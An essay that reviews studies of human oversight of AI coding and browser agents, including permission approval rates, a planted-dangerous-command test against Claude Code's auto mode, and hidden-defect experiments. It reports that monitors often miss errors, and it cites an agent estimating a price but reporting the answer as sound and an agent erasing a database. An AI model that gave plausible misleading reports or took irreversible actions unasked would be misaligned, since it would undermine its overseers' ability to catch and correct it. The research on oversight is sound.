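Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A rate this high could result from careless checking or from careful checking of mostly safe commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands. The same applies to an earlier figure of 93 percent, which Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* took as a sign that the human check was not working. Users reject 39 percent of the plans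 Claude Code presents, so they do not approve everything by reflex.

Users check agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined users who had signed up since September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. The share of turns they interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5 percent to about 9 percent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

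Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder interprets it more cautiously, saying that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Experienced users may also interrupt more per turn because they set longer tasks, which give them more occasions to interrupt. Only about a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. The data show that people check less beforehand and interrupt somewhat more, but don't measure how many mistakes they miss.

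### A planted command

To measure missed errors, researchers need to know where the errors are. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

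Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode, an automatic check that blocks actions it classifies as risky. Its published totals give this breakdown:

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers tended to miss the same commands as auto mode.

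The study has weaknesses. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a deleted file would not have harmed them, so they had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But the catch rate was only 13.6 percent, so people at work could catch such commands three times as often and still miss most of them.

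### Code that looked fine

Finding a subtle mistake in finished work takes longer than rejecting a dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers had the agent deliver code with a hidden defect that passed the supplied tests. They warned participants in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions.

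One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. The other 43 failed at different points:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
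| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence that could have revealed the defect. Most of these people had done some extra checking. They also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the failed tasks for which they gave a rating.

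Participants improved from 28 percent in the first half to 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. This gives some support to Article 14's idea that awareness helps, although they had also had practice and one reported starting to suspect a trap. The improvement may not last in ordinary work. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people.

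The tasks were short, and success ranged from 8 percent on the hardest defect to 75 percent on the easiest. The 39 percent figure therefore applies to these defects and isn't a general catch rate for programmers.

### Office tasks and plausible reports

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it could not find the real one, and only three of those users noticed.

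In the second study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. They identified 39 percent of wrong answers when they saw the steps as a flowchart, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The researchers then built an improved display around that list. It helped people find errors faster, but overall accuracy hardly changed (77 percent against 73). When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. These figures are rough because the study had so few participants, but they suggest that designers can't count on a clearer report alone to improve checking.

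### Where the comparison holds

The five steps of supervision show which lessons carry over. A fault in an agent's work often produces no sign. Vasquez only had to look up to see Elaine Herzberg, who was in plain view for more than five seconds, whereas a programmer checking for a refund error has to think of the right test first. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the tests supplied in Dissanayake's study were accurate, but people concluded more from them than they showed.

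A test driver who looks away for five seconds may miss the only chance to act, but a programmer supervising an AI agent can review the code after the agent has written it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and mostly reviewed the result afterwards.

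The developers found the agent's code difficult to review because there was so much of it, and they understood it only superficially because they had not written it. If they asked the agent to fix one problem, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. Supervisors can also run several agents at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually keeps three or four sessions going and checks in when needed.

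Driver-monitoring cameras have no obvious counterpart in the supervision of AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded where participants looked, and found no reliable difference in gaze between those who caught a defect and those who missed it. Participants who caught the defect spent longer on the task, 10.8 minutes on average against 5.8, and spent more of that time not typing. They may have been reading or thinking, but the logs are not enough to confirm it.

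The older accidents seem most relevant to how supervisors understand what an agent has done. The reactor operators interpreted new readings to fit a belief they already held, and an agent's fluent account can give its supervisor such a belief. Some developers in Dhanorkar's study treated an agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 73 users rated the more severe kinds of agent failure as harder to notice. These ratings are users' impressions rather than measurements of how often they missed failures, but they are consistent with the experiments.

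Bainbridge's worry about lost skills also has some support. In Dissanayake's study, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If agents do the work that beginners used to learn from, fewer people may develop the skill to check it. But the study did not follow anyone over time, so it cannot show that using agents erodes skill.

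### When the time limit returns

Supervisors who review work before it takes effect don't face a sudden handover. A developer who reads code before releasing it has until the release to step in, and can take an hour to do so without harm. The aviation and driving results on reaction times therefore have little relevance to this kind of supervision.

People supervising AI agents also have limited time to intervene when an agent is about to do something that nobody can undo. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a case in which an agent made by the software company Replit erased a database. If an agent runs such a command without asking, the damage may be complete before its user has read the first line of output.

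Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones. Claude classified the actions for this estimate, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of them were simulated.

A permission request holds the action until the user answers, which gives the user the otherwise missing time to check it. But the testers who approved the planted command had that time and mostly did not use it. Asking only about irreversible actions should help, since people caught more dangerous commands when they had answered fewer requests. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But even early in a session, the testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands, so asking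 less often is unlikely to be enough.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and planting known errors to see whether users notice them. Planted errors would also show how often supervisors catch faults, a figure that is missing for reactors, aircraft and cars. An employer can put a harmless mistake in a draft far more easily than an airline can block a speed probe in flight. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff instead of improving the system.
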